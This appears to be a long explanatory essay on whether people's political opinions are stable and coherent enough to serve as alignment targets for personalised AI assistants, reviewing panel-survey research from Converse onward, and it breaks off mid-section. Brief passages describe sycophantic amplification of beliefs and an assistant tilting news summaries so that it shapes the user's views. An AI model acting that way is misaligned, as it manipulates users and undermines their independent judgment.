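# Do ordinary people hold coherent enough political views to serve as alignment targets?

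## What it would mean to align a model with a person's political views

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Most alignment work concerns people in general, but some researchers want to fit models to individuals, and a few proposals extend this to a person's politics. Such an assistant might summarise a tax bill or compare two candidates in light of its user's beliefs. This requires users to have political beliefs definite enough to match, and political scientists have disagreed about whether people have such beliefs since Philip Converse published *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964).

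Suppose that in March a user tells an assistant that the government should cut foreign aid, and in May she says that it should increase aid. The assistant stores both remarks. In June she asks for help choosing between two candidates who disagree about aid. Her remarks could differ for several reasons. She may have changed her mind. She may never have had a view, and said whatever came to mind each time. The March conversation may have been about the budget deficit and the May one about a famine, so that she was in effect answering two different questions. Or the leader of her party may have changed position in April, and she followed. The assistant should use only the May remark if she changed her mind, and neither remark if she had no view, but it can't tell from the stored text which explanation is right.

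The March remark serves here as an alignment target, meaning whatever people train or instruct a model to match. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use the term more narrowly, for a data structure that developers can turn into a score and then train a model to raise. The wider sense suits politics better, because much personalization (adapting a model's answers to one user) involves no training. What a model should match about a person is a separate question. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, asked whether an agent should do what its user intends or what is good for the user. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, splits the choice of target into a normative problem of deciding what the target ought to be, an epistemic problem of finding out what people in fact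 want, and a dynamic problem that arises when the target moves. Survey research has a lot of evidence on whether people have definite views for a model to find and whether those views are stable, but it cannot decide what the target ought to be.

Interest in aligning models with individuals comes from dissatisfaction with the usual training method. Developers collect ratings from many people, train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, and use its predictions to train the assistant. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that this fits the assistant to an "average user" who resembles nobody. If 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct, against the preference of the 40 percent. To the worry that preferences are too unstable to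 train on, Gârbacea answers that some are fairly stable (communication style, level of expertise, topics of interest) and that others, such as urgency or tolerance for risk, properly vary with the situation, but does not include political opinions in either group.

Companies have been more cautious about personalizing a model's politics than its style. OpenAI wrote in *How should AI systems behave* (2023) that each user should be able to customize an AI within limits that society sets, but warned of "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* makes objectivity the default on contested political topics and adds user controls. For now, then, an assistant fitted to a user's politics is more likely to result from the user's own settings, or as a by-product of general personalization, than to be an advertised feature.

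Early work on matching opinions dates from 2023. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center surveys and compared language models' answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. They offered the comparison as a probe and warned against indiscriminately optimizing models for it. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) moved from groups to individuals, using some of a respondent's survey answers to predict the others.

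### Three routes to a personalized model

The simplest method is to put a profile of the person in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. In one prompt, Hwang and colleagues describe a conservative, Republican, Roman Catholic person aged 30 to 49, add two of that person's opinions about guns, and ask how important the person would think it is for gun owners without children at home to take safety courses. ChatGPT's custom instructions are a commercial version of this method. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes them as direct guidance from the user about what the assistant should know and how it should respond. The model itself doesn't change, and the user can read the profile and delete lines from it. But a profile is short, so two opinions about guns have to stand in for everything else the person thinks about guns, and perhaps about many other subjects.

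A second route is memory, in which the system compiles the profile itself from past conversations. According to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all adopted memory that persists between sessions. ChatGPT's first version, from April 2024, kept a list of notes, and OpenAI admits in *Dreaming* that such notes "tend to go stale over time". Since 2025 a background process has also drawn on the chat history, and the 2026 version revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026.

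That works because a trip has an end date. Since an opinion about foreign aid has no end date, the passage of time alone doesn't prompt the system to revise the March note. The user can correct an outdated memory by hand, but someone who has forgotten the March conversation has little reason to look for one.

Training, unlike prompting, changes the model. The user repeatedly picks the better of two answers, or rates each one, and a reward model learns to predict that user's judgments. Developers then train the assistant, or a small set of added parameters specific to that user, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), this method needs a lot of data from each user, takes more computing than prompting, and risks overfitting, which means learning the quirks of a few examples along with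 the general pattern.

A model can be trained on survey answers instead of ratings. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained a separate model for each of 21 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. They chose three respondents for each point on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, trained each model on 67 of the person's answers, and held back 12 for testing. A model received its main reward when its answer matched the respondent's. The paper opens with the prospect of "digital twins" that would vote on people's behalf.

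This procedure treats the recorded answer as the truth, so if a respondent would have answered differently a month later, the model has learned something false. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises existing personalized alignment methods more generally for typically relying on static preferences and limited feedback. A mistake is also harder to remove from a trained model than from a profile because, as Klingefjord and colleagues point out, it is very hard to see how any single comparison influences a model's output.

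### Four tests for a usable target

Klingefjord and colleagues, writing about the values of a whole population, say that an alignment target should, among other things, generalize to situations nobody asked about and be hard for outsiders to manipulate. A target based on one person's politics has four requirements. The person's answer to a political question should last over time, fit their other views well enough to help predict them, survive a change of wording, and be more than a product of their party or the system used to ask the question. An answer can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others.

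Researchers test whether people's answers last by using a panel survey, in which they ask the same people the same questions two or more times. In an ordinary poll, they ask different people each time, so they can miss changes that cancel out. If half the public wants to cut foreign aid in March and half wants to cut it in May, perhaps nobody has changed their mind, or perhaps everybody has. Researchers can distinguish these cases only with a panel, which is one reason Pew Research Center (2015) gave for building its own.

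The simplest summary of a panel is retest agreement, the share of questions a person answers the same way when asked again. It can overstate how many people hold a settled view, because people who guess will sometimes repeat their answer by chance. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question twice. Forty have a settled view and repeat it. The other 60 toss a coin each time, and about 30 of them will give the same answer twice. Agreement is then about 70 percent, although only 40 percent of the group holds a view.

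The opposite mistake is also possible, because someone whose opinion lies between "cut a little" and "keep the same" may tick one box in March and the other in May without changing their mind. This is measurement error, which is variation that comes from the question or the scale rather than the person's view. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, write the standard model as *y* = *Y* + ε, where *Y* is the person's true position, *y* is the answer the survey records, and ε is the error. Trochim, in *Measurement Error*, divides the error into random and systematic parts. Random error pushes answers in no consistent direction, so it tends to cancel when researchers average many answers. Systematic error, such as that from a loaded question, pushes answers the same way every time, so averaging does not remove it.

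If a person gives two different answers to the same question, the difference could be real change or error, and the two answers alone are not enough to tell which. Keskintürk and colleagues ran simulations to test how much researchers can learn from panel data. They concluded that researchers can narrow down how many people changed, and by how much, but can reliably identify *who* changed only under very narrow conditions. A personalized assistant would need to identify who changed. The assistant in the foreign aid case is also in a worse position than a survey researcher, because its user did not answer the same question twice.

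The equation assumes that a true position exists, and Keskintürk and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss people who hold contradictory ideas or are ambivalent. Response instability, meaning that people give different answers to the same question at different times, can therefore be interpreted in two ways. If it is noise around a real opinion, an assistant could estimate that opinion by averaging many remarks. If it comes from non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no view on the matter, more data will not help because there is no opinion to estimate. Much of the later argument depends on how much of the instability comes from each source.

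An assistant can't ask a person about every issue, so it matters whether the person's views fit together. Converse called this fit "constraint" and defined it as how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes could predict the others. In his example, a person who opposes expanding Social Security, the US public pension system, probably also opposes sharply progressive income taxes and the nationalization of private industries.

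Researchers usually measure constraint with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two things go together. If the public splits evenly on two issues, say foreign aid and defence spending, a correlation of 0 means that guessing each person's side on defence from their side on aid will be right for 50 people in 100, no better than chance. With a correlation of 0.2 the guess is right for 60, with 0.6 for 80, and with 1 for everyone. A negative correlation is just as useful once the guess is reversed. Even at 0.6, an assistant that guessed a person's views on ten issues it hadn't asked about would get two wrong on average, with no way to tell which two. Random measurement error pulls correlations toward 0, so the link between people's underlying views may be stronger than the link between their answers.

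A correlation also describes a group, while the target is one person. Someone might have spent thirty years wanting lower foreign aid, strict gun laws, high farm subsidies and a ban on abortion. These idiosyncratic views are stable, but an assistant couldn't infer any of them from the others, so it could use each one only after the user had stated it. A person's answers can also be consistent with one another but unstable over time. The same person may give consistently conservative answers after watching a debate one evening and consistently liberal ones later.

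Converse also drew a distinction that Coppock and Green (2020) later formalised in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* Views can go together at one moment (static constraint) without a change in one causing a change in the others (dynamic constraint). Static constraint would let the assistant guess the user's view on defence in March. The assistant should revise that guess when she changes her mind about aid in May only if her views also have dynamic constraint. Testing for that takes an experiment in which researchers shift one opinion and measure whether the others change.

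A person's answers can be stable over time and still depend on how the question is worded. Someone may say in every interview for ten years that the country spends too much on "foreign aid", and also that it spends too little on food and medicine for poor countries. Retest agreement would be perfect for both questions. Some of this difference is reasonable, since foreign aid includes more than food and medicine. A clearer test uses two wordings that describe the same policy, such as a sum of money given once in dollars and once as a share of the budget. If the answer changes, it is at least partly a constructed preference, one the person forms while answering, and whoever writes the question partly shapes it. Assistants are very vulnerable to this problem because their users describe policies in whatever terms come up in conversation.

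Independence is the hardest requirement to state fairly, since nobody forms political opinions alone. Converse held that political ideas spread from a small number of creative sources in "packages", which people come to see as natural wholes. A loyal partisan who has absorbed such a package will look highly constrained, and her answers will last as long as the party's position does. Converse also considered a supporter whose party reverses itself on a policy she favours. Once she notices, she can think less of the party or change her mind about the policy, and whichever attitude changes was the less central of the two. If she changes her mind about the policy, the assistant had recorded the party's position as hers. She may still be behaving sensibly, as people do when they rely on an adviser they trust. But then the assistant should match her trust in the party, because the recorded opinion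 will mislead it once the party changes position.

Asking people for their views can also change those views. Survey researchers worry about panel conditioning, in which panelists change their beliefs or behavior merely through being exposed to questions and answering them (Pew Research Center, *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, 2021). An assistant does far more than ask questions, and Großmann uses the term performative target shift for cases in which an AI system's actions influence the preferences that people later judge it by. Suppose the assistant had taken the March remark seriously and tilted every later summary of the news toward cutting aid. The user might well have repeated her answer in May, and she might have held it firmly by the following March. A panel survey would then record a stable opinion that the assistant had helped to create.

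## Panel surveys and the stability of political answers

The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and asked them about eight policies. The questions included whether the United States should give economic help to poor countries even if they couldn't pay for it, and whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse reported that on a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with 10 in 20 if everyone had tossed a coin.

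Party loyalties were much steadier than views on any of the policies. Converse thought this ironic, because in theory people support a party to get certain policies, and so should hold on to the policies more firmly than to the party. Of the eight policy items, the two that concerned black Americans, on school desegregation and on fair treatment in jobs and housing, were the most stable, with guaranteed employment close behind. The item on private business was the least stable, followed by foreign economic aid and foreign military aid.

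Two interviews are not enough to separate real change from random fluctuation (Zaller and Feldman 1992), but a third helps. If people change their minds gradually, their 1956 answers should predict their 1960 answers less well than they predict their 1958 answers. If the correlation is 0.4 over each two-year gap, and each round of changes is unrelated to the one before, the correlation over four years should be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In Converse's data, the correlation hardly fell over the longer gap. *Nonattitudes*, Smith's (1981) review of the dispute that followed, reports two-year correlations between about 0.3 and 0.5, and four-year correlations that were typically just as high.

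Converse explained this with a "black and white" model, in which some people hold a fixed view on an issue and everyone else answers at random. In the earlier example of 100 people, 40 have a settled view and 60 toss a coin. About 70 of them repeat their first answer whether they are asked again after two years or four, because a coin toss is equally likely to match after either gap. If the public splits evenly on the question, the correlation between first and later answers is 0.4 over any gap, which equals the share of people with settled views.

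The model can also be tested by dividing the 100 people according to whether they changed sides between the first two interviews. All 30 who changed are coin-tossers, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be 0. The 70 who repeated their answer are 40 people with settled views and 30 coin-tossers who matched by luck, so their correlation should be 40/70, or about 0.57. Converse ran this test on the private-business item, which he picked because it was remote from most people's lives and little had happened in those years to change anyone's mind about it. The correlation for the whole sample between 1956 and 1958 was 0.24. Given that figure, the model predicted that the correlation between 1958 and 1960 would be 0.00 for people who had changed sides and 0.47 for those who had not, and he found 0.004 and 0.49.

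None of the other items fit the coin-toss model as well. In Converse's illustration, an item might give 0.07 and 0.35 where the model predicts 0.00 and 0.47. He attributed the difference to a small "third force" of people who had moved from one real opinion to another. The evidence for the pure coin-toss model therefore comes from one item out of eight, the one he expected to suit it best, and he extended the model to the others by analogy.

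If the model is even roughly right, repetition is weak evidence that a person has a view. Someone who picks between two answers at random will give the same one three times in a row one time in four. Converse estimated that fewer than 20 percent of Americans had a real opinion on the private-business item. If exactly 20 in 100 did, 20 of the other 80 would also have given the same answer three times in a row. So if a user stated the same position to an assistant on three separate occasions, there would be only an even chance that the user had a real opinion.

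### Achen and the vagueness of questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to vague questions. The statement about "economic help to the poorer countries", for example, doesn't specify an amount or a country. Someone who has always wanted to pay for famine relief but never for dams could agree with it in 1956 and disagree in 1958. Achen estimated how much of the variation in answers came from vagueness in the questions and response categories. When he applied the estimates to Converse's panel, he found that nearly all the inconsistency came from the questions.

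Corrections for measurement error usually need three waves of interviews. In the simplest version, the correlation between two years equals the reliability of the question (the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's true positions) multiplied by the stability of those true positions. Over four years the two stabilities multiply together, but the reliability enters only once. The stabilities therefore cancel in this ratio:

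reliability = (1956–58 correlation × 1958–60 correlation) ÷ 1956–60 correlation

If all three correlations are 0.4, the reliability is 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 0.4, and the stability of the true positions is 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1. Converse took this flat pattern as evidence of random answers. Under this model, it implies instead that people's opinions did not change in four years and that the questions measured them badly.

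The calculation works only if everyone has a true position, errors in different years are unrelated to each other and to those positions, the question is equally reliable every time, and changes after 1958 don't depend on where people stood before then. For the 100 people above, whose three correlations are all 0.4, it gives perfectly stable opinions for the whole group, although 60 of them have no opinion. We can't use this kind of correction to determine whether non-attitudes exist, because it counts all short-lived random variation as error in the question.

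Many researchers tried to separate the two accounts another way, by comparing well-informed and poorly informed people. Vague questions should make both groups' answers equally unstable, while a lack of opinions should cause instability mainly among the poorly informed. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, describe the results as mixed. Some studies, including Achen's, found little difference in stability between the groups, and others found differences that were often small.

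Converse had a different reply to the charge of bad questions. He picked out people who had raised a particular controversy unprompted in the open-ended parts of their interviews. Their answers on that controversy were nearly as stable as party loyalty, so the same question seemed to work well for people who cared about the subject. He also expected politicians to be far more consistent, with about 18 in 20 taking the same side after two years, but he inferred that figure from how members of Congress voted. Smith objected that Converse had no panel of American politicians and had often asked them notably different questions from those he asked the public. According to Freeder and colleagues, later studies that used identical questions did find politicians and other elites more stable.

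There is also evidence that surveys collect opinions from people who have none. In an experiment on the 1978 General Social Survey, which Smith describes, interviewers asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When interviewers didn't mention "don't know" as an option, 4.7 percent of people gave that answer, compared with 22.4 percent when they did. In an older study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, between 14 and 47 percent of people who couldn't define a term in a question offered an opinion anyway. Smith thought that both camps distinguished too sharply between having an attitude and not having one. A person may understand a question they have never considered and answer with a sincere first reaction. Whether that reaction counts as an attitude depends partly on the definition, but under either definition an assistant would be wrong to store it as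 a lasting commitment.

### Averaging answers to many questions

Snyder, Ansolabehere and Rodden (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, tried to reduce measurement error by combining many questions about one policy area into a single score, so that random errors tend to cancel out. Some scores combined more than 20 questions. They concluded that stable opinions on broad areas of policy are widespread among Americans.

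How much averaging helps is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a survey asks *k* questions in each of two years and puts all the answers on a common scale with a variance of 1. Let *s* be the correlation between answers to the same question in the two years, *c* the correlation between one question in the first year and a different one in the second, and *w* the correlation between two different questions in the same year. Each year's total then has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*w*, because every question contributes 1 and every ordered pair of different questions contributes *w*. By the same reasoning, the covariance between the two totals is *ks* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation of the whole scale over time:

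(*s* + (*k* − 1)*c*) ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*w*)

In the American National Election Studies panel of 1972–76, *s* was about 0.43 for single economic questions. If *c* is 0.25 and *w* is 0.30, which are illustrative values, a four-question scale has a correlation of (0.43 + 0.75) ÷ (1 + 0.90) = 0.62, even though the individual answers are no more stable.

The middle column below extends this calculation to longer scales. The last column repeats it with *s* lowered to 0.25, the same value as *c*. In that case, a person's 1972 answer on health insurance predicts their 1976 answer on the same issue no better than it predicts their 1976 answer on taxes.

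| Number of questions | Scale correlation if *s* = 0.43 | Scale correlation if *s* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| No limit | 0.83 | 0.83 |

With 25 questions the two columns nearly agree, and in the limit of many questions *s* drops out, leaving *c* ÷ *w*. A long scale can therefore be very stable even if people have no lasting views on particular policies beyond a general leaning. This matters for alignment targets because users often ask about particular policies. An assistant might learn from a stable economic score that a user generally wants the government to do more, but not whether she would support a given health insurance bill.

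Averaging also reduces random noise whatever its source. Suppose a person who leans slightly left answers each of 25 questions by tossing a weighted coin that comes up liberal 60 percent of the time. She will give about 15 liberal answers in any year, so her score will look fairly steady. But the chance that she gives the same answer to any one question twice is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent, barely better than with a fair coin. Her answers would change this often even if every question were clearly worded. Freeder and colleagues make the same point with an equation in which a survey answer is the person's true attitude plus three kinds of noise: error in the question, the mix of considerations that come to mind (Zaller's account of instability), and ignorance of where the parties stand. Averaging reduces all three, so the rise in stability cannot show that error in the question was the main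 source of noise.

### Stability and knowledge of party positions

Freeder and colleagues grouped people by whether they knew which positions belong to which side, which Converse had called knowing "what goes with what". They thought earlier researchers had compared the wrong groups, since knowing how long a senator's term lasts may have little to do with having a stable opinion on taxes. Some panels had asked respondents to place themselves and the parties or presidential candidates on the same scales. Respondents counted as knowing an issue if they put the Democrat to the left of the Republican in both interviews. Those who gave both the same position, or said they didn't know, counted as not knowing it.

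Their main example is the 1972–76 panel, with 475 respondents and four economic issues: taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, government health insurance, and aid to minorities. Averaging answers to the four raised the correlation over time from 0.43 to 0.61. Knowledge of the candidates' positions made a large difference to the correlation for the four-item score, but general political knowledge made little. The correlation was 0.57 for the fifth of respondents with the least general knowledge and 0.67 for those with the most.

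| Issues on which the respondent placed the candidates correctly | Correlation, 1972–76 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 35% |
| One | 0.55 | 25% |
| Two | 0.54 | 13% |
| Three | 0.79 | 20% |
| Four | 0.88 | 8% |

The shares are based on 336 people, so the top group has only about 27 members. The 95 percent confidence interval around that group's 0.88 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.94. For the bottom group, which has about 118 people, it runs from about 0.19 to 0.51. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

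The pattern also appears in the British Election Study panel of 1992–97, where the correlation was 0.23 for people who placed the parties correctly on none of four economic issues and 0.76 for those who did so on all four. The top group made up 40 percent of the British panel, compared with 8 percent of the American one. Freeder and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of the British public had at least moderately stable views in the mid-1990s, but only about 40 percent did by the end of the decade, when the parties differed less. If that is right, how many people can serve as alignment targets depends partly on how clearly their country's parties disagree.

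They made their estimate for the United States in two steps. They first counted the people in groups whose correlation was at least 0.70, which gave 25 to 50 percent of the public, depending on the panel. Then they separated people who agreed with their own party on an issue from those who knew its position and disagreed. On most issues, the views of those who disagreed also fluctuated widely. Only 70 to 80 percent of the people who know the positions agree with their party on any one issue, so the estimate fell to 20 to 40 percent.

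That estimate depends on the chosen cutoff. A correlation of 0.70 describes a group, so there will be some people with unstable views in groups above the cutoff and some with stable views in groups below it. The four-item scales cover only economic issues. On single questions about abortion or about busing children to desegregate schools, even people who couldn't place the parties held moderately stable views. Freeder and colleagues also expected stability to rise as polarization made more Americans aware of where the parties stand, and their newest panel ended in March 2016.

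One objection to their conclusion that the instability is mostly in people's opinions, and not in the questions, is that people who know where the parties stand tend to hold more extreme views on the combined scales. A correlation measures the variation in true positions as a share of all variation, so the same amount of error lowers it less in a group whose members are far apart. If the error has a variance of 1 in two groups, while true positions have a variance of 4 in one and 1 in the other, the correlations will be 4/5 = 0.80 and 1/2 = 0.50, even though the question works equally well for both groups and nobody has changed their mind.

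If error is equal in both groups, this could account for the difference between 0.88 and 0.36 only if the variance of true positions were about 13 times as large among the knowledgeable, which would make their recorded scores spread more than twice as widely. That seems a lot, but single questions provide better evidence. On these, the less knowledgeable have the wider spread, because they often take extreme positions on both sides, which cancel out in an average. Their correlations are still lower. Since their answers vary more in total and a smaller share of that variation is stable, they must have more unstable variation too.

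Freeder and colleagues also measured how far people's answers moved. On single questions, rescaled to run from 1 to 7, the average change between interviews was 1.22 points. They then compared the same person's answers on issues where that person could and couldn't place the parties, which rules out explanations based on age, education or general attentiveness. Correct placement went with a change about 0.26 points smaller, or about 0.50 points smaller when people also agreed with their party. These differences are real, but much less striking than 0.88 against 0.36. An assistant that knew its user could place the parties on an issue would have reason to trust her answer somewhat more, and more still if she agreed with her party.

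The instability of people who disagree with their party is harder to interpret, because their answers in the first interview determine whether they are placed in that group. A Democrat who has always supported public health insurance, but misread the scale in 1972, would count as disagreeing with her party. If she read it correctly in 1976, she would seem to have changed her mind. Some of the group's instability could therefore be measurement error. But people who disagreed with their party about marijuana, abortion, busing or women's rights gave stable answers, perhaps because those questions are easier to understand or because people care more about them.

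Freeder and colleagues take no position on which way causation runs between knowledge and stability. People may learn where their party stands and adopt its position, or accept arguments only from their own side. Or they may care about an issue first, and then find out where the parties stand to choose between them. The direction hardly matters for predicting whether an answer will last, but it matters a great deal for deciding what to match, since a view taken from the party may change when the party does. Freeder and colleagues suspect that people often follow their party, because stable views that differ from the party's are so rare, but correlations between two interviews can't establish this.

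Asking more questions does not seem to make the least informed people's answers as stable as those of the best informed. For people who couldn't place the parties on any issue, going from one question to four barely raised the correlation. There are too few placement questions to build longer scales, so Freeder and colleagues used general knowledge to check the 25-item economic scale that Snyder and colleagues had taken from the 1992–96 American panel. Among the least informed fifth, the correlation rose from 0.22 with one question to 0.52 with 25. Among the best informed, it rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The least informed were therefore only about as stable on 25 questions as the best informed were on one. General knowledge distinguished people with stable answers from those with unstable ones well in this panel, and much better than it had in the 1970s, so the case for looking only at knowledge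 of party positions is weaker than the 1972–76 results suggest.

### Issue publics

People who are unstable on most issues may still hold firm views on one or two. Converse called the people with a real opinion on a given controversy its "issue public". He roughly identified one for each of his eight items by excluding everyone who changed sides or ever admitted to having no opinion. None of the eight included a clear majority of the electorate. The number of people who belonged to all eight, and the number who belonged to none, were each more than five times what chance would produce. But memberships mostly varied from person to person, so someone might have firm opinions about race and none about foreign aid, or the reverse.

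Converse defined these groups by their stable answers, so their stability proves nothing by itself. The independent evidence comes from his finding about people who raised a controversy unprompted. He also found that among people who cared about two issues, views on those issues were much more closely correlated than in the public at large.

The 20 to 40 percent of people with stable views on one issue are not always the same people as those with stable views on another, so an assistant personalizing to a user might have one or two good targets and none for the rest of politics. Converse's result suggests looking for the good targets by giving more weight to subjects the user raises repeatedly without being asked. This would be a rough guide, since people also raise subjects because of the news or their work. An assistant that asked for the user's view on every issue, as a survey does, would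 lose this signal.

### Between fixed views and coin tosses

Converse's model originally included two kinds of people, and the third force was added later. Hill and Kriesi (2001), in *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, included the third kind from the start. They used a Swiss panel interviewed four times between December 1993 and autumn 1995 about six policies to reduce car pollution, such as speed limits, a carbon dioxide tax and car-free zones. For each policy, they assumed that the public contained opinion holders, who never change sides; durable changers, who change sides once; and vacillating changers, whose answer in each interview is independent of their earlier ones.

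Researchers can't directly observe which group a respondent belongs to. Someone who crosses sides twice must be a vacillator, but someone who agrees four times could be an opinion holder or a lucky vacillator. Hill and Kriesi therefore used a mixture model, which estimates the sizes of the groups and their answering habits together. The computer starts with a guess about both, calculates each person's probability of belonging to each group, uses those probabilities to revise the guess, and repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

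Depending on the policy, 37 to 58 percent of the sample were opinion holders, 39 to 58 percent vacillated, and 2 to 8 percent made a durable change. More people held real opinions than Converse found on his worst item, but lasting changes of mind were rare, even though Switzerland was publicly debating these policies at the time. If a Swiss user had told an assistant in spring that she opposed a carbon tax and in summer that she favoured one, she would much more likely have been vacillating than have durably changed her mind.

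Hill and Kriesi tested whether vacillators were equally likely to agree and disagree, as Converse's model requires, and rejected this for every policy of the six except a large increase in the price of petrol. On promoting electric vehicles, vacillators agreed about 70 percent of the time, disagreed 24 percent of the time and otherwise gave no opinion. Hill and Kriesi see this as a sign of ambivalence, in which people have reasons on both sides but more on one. Their model gives every vacillator the same 70 percent chance of agreeing, so it can't show whether each of them leans toward electric vehicles or whether some lean strongly and others not at all. If each of them leans that way, an assistant would learn about the Swiss public but nothing about its own user.

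Hill and Kriesi also argue against measurement error as the main explanation. Vacillators' answers varied two to three times as much as those of opinion holders, and they find it implausible that the same question would be so much vaguer for some people than for others. But the model sorts people partly by how much their answers vary, which weakens this argument. A person with a steady view near the middle could cross the line by accident and be classed as a vacillator. The model also fit the two or three most common patterns of answers poorly, so the percentages are best read as approximate.

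Other recent work finds more stability. In *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, Freeze and Montgomery (2015) analysed American panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s with a method that tries to separate people's views on a policy area from the effects of how a survey measures them. They found a surprising degree of stability in all three periods and at every level of political sophistication. These results may conflict less with those of Freeder and colleagues than they seem to, because general sophistication differs from knowing where the parties stand on one issue, and because estimating a person's underlying view of a policy area removes random noise from all sources, much as averaging does.

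In *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint*, Nepaul and Stern (2026) reach a less favourable result for single issues. They divided the variation in people's answers into lasting differences between people, shared effects of events, and short-lived shocks. In the US General Social Survey, party and ideological identification were fairly stable, but views on immigrants and on military, welfare and environmental spending were not, and short-lived shocks accounted for most of the variation in those views. In a British internet panel, attitudes such as trust in members of Parliament and a sense of duty to vote were stable. Their model doesn't separate measurement error from changing considerations, so Achen's question about the source of the instability remains open.

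Answers seem to be more stable when interviews are closer together, which is one more reason to doubt that unstable answers are purely random. In a panel from the 1976 election year, the four-item correlation was 0.68 even among people who couldn't place the candidates on any of the issues, who made up 57 percent of the sample. Over the four years from 1972 to 1976, the comparable figure was 0.36. Stability was also high in a 2015–16 panel with less than four months between interviews, and Freeder and colleagues think the short gaps are the likely reason in both cases. If people answered at random, their answers would be no more stable over four months than over four years. These are different surveys with different respondents, and people may simply remember their earlier answers when the gap is short. Still, many uninformed people probably have leanings that last for some months and then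 fade. If so, an assistant would do better to discard old political remarks than to average them with new ones.

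## Correlations between issues and the structure of political views

An assistant that discards old political remarks has to infer more of a user's views from the few recent ones. How well it can do this depends on how well a person's view on one issue predicts their views on others. In 1958, researchers asked candidates for the US Congress and a national sample of the public comparable questions, and Converse compared how strongly the answers were correlated within each group. Four questions concerned domestic policy, including federal aid to education, and three concerned foreign policy, including economic aid.

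| Average correlation | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between issues and party | 0.39 | 0.11 |

These averages ignore whether a correlation is positive or negative, and some correlations had opposite signs in the two groups. Candidates who supported federal aid to education tended to favour an active American role abroad (0.35), since both positions counted as liberal. Among the public, supporters of education aid were slightly less likely to favour one (−0.17). For this pair of issues, assuming no connection would have predicted voters' views better than assuming they followed the candidates' pattern.

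Achen's criticism of vague questions applies here too, because random error pulls correlations toward 0. If each question has a reliability of 0.4, as in the earlier example, a recorded correlation of 0.23 implies a correlation of roughly 0.23 ÷ 0.4, or 0.58, between people's underlying views. That is higher than the candidates' recorded 0.53, although correction would raise theirs too. But the correction again assumes that everyone has an underlying view, and it cannot turn a negative correlation into a positive one. An assistant also couldn't infer one view from another as accurately as a correlation of 0.58 suggests, because it would be working from people's noisy remarks.

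Converse also examined whether people used the ideas that are supposed to link political positions. When people discussed the parties and candidates in their own words in 1956, only 2.5 percent relied on an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative, and another 9 percent mentioned one in passing. The largest group, 42 percent, talked about which social groups a party would help or hurt. In 1960 interviewers asked the same people which party was more conservative and what that meant. About 17 percent gave a broad answer, such as a difference in the parties' attitudes to change or federal power, and 37 percent could not say what it meant. Most of the others thought it was about spending or saving public money.

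One man in the survey called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working people against the rich. He also felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse thought the man would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what Socialists usually wanted. An assistant would have guessed wrong if it had inferred his answer from his label or his label from his answer.

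### Dividing answers into ideology, stable views and instability

Weak correlations between issues could mean that people have no views, or that they have firm views in unusual combinations. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) estimates how much each possibility contributes, using two surveys designed for *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (Broockman, 2015). In early January 2014, 1,137 Americans answered 13 policy questions, and 513 answered again in late February. Most questions offered seven concrete policies, with the status quo in the middle, the typical Democratic and Republican positions on either side of it, and more extreme policies beyond those.

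The model treats each answer as a position on a continuous scale, which cutpoints then convert into one of the options. That position is the sum of three terms:

position = *b* × *θ* + *ν* + *ε*

Here *θ* is the person's place on a single ideological dimension, and *b* measures how strongly that dimension affects views on the issue. The second term, *ν*, is the person's idiosyncratic view of that issue, which stays the same in both interviews. The last term, *ε*, takes a new value in each interview.

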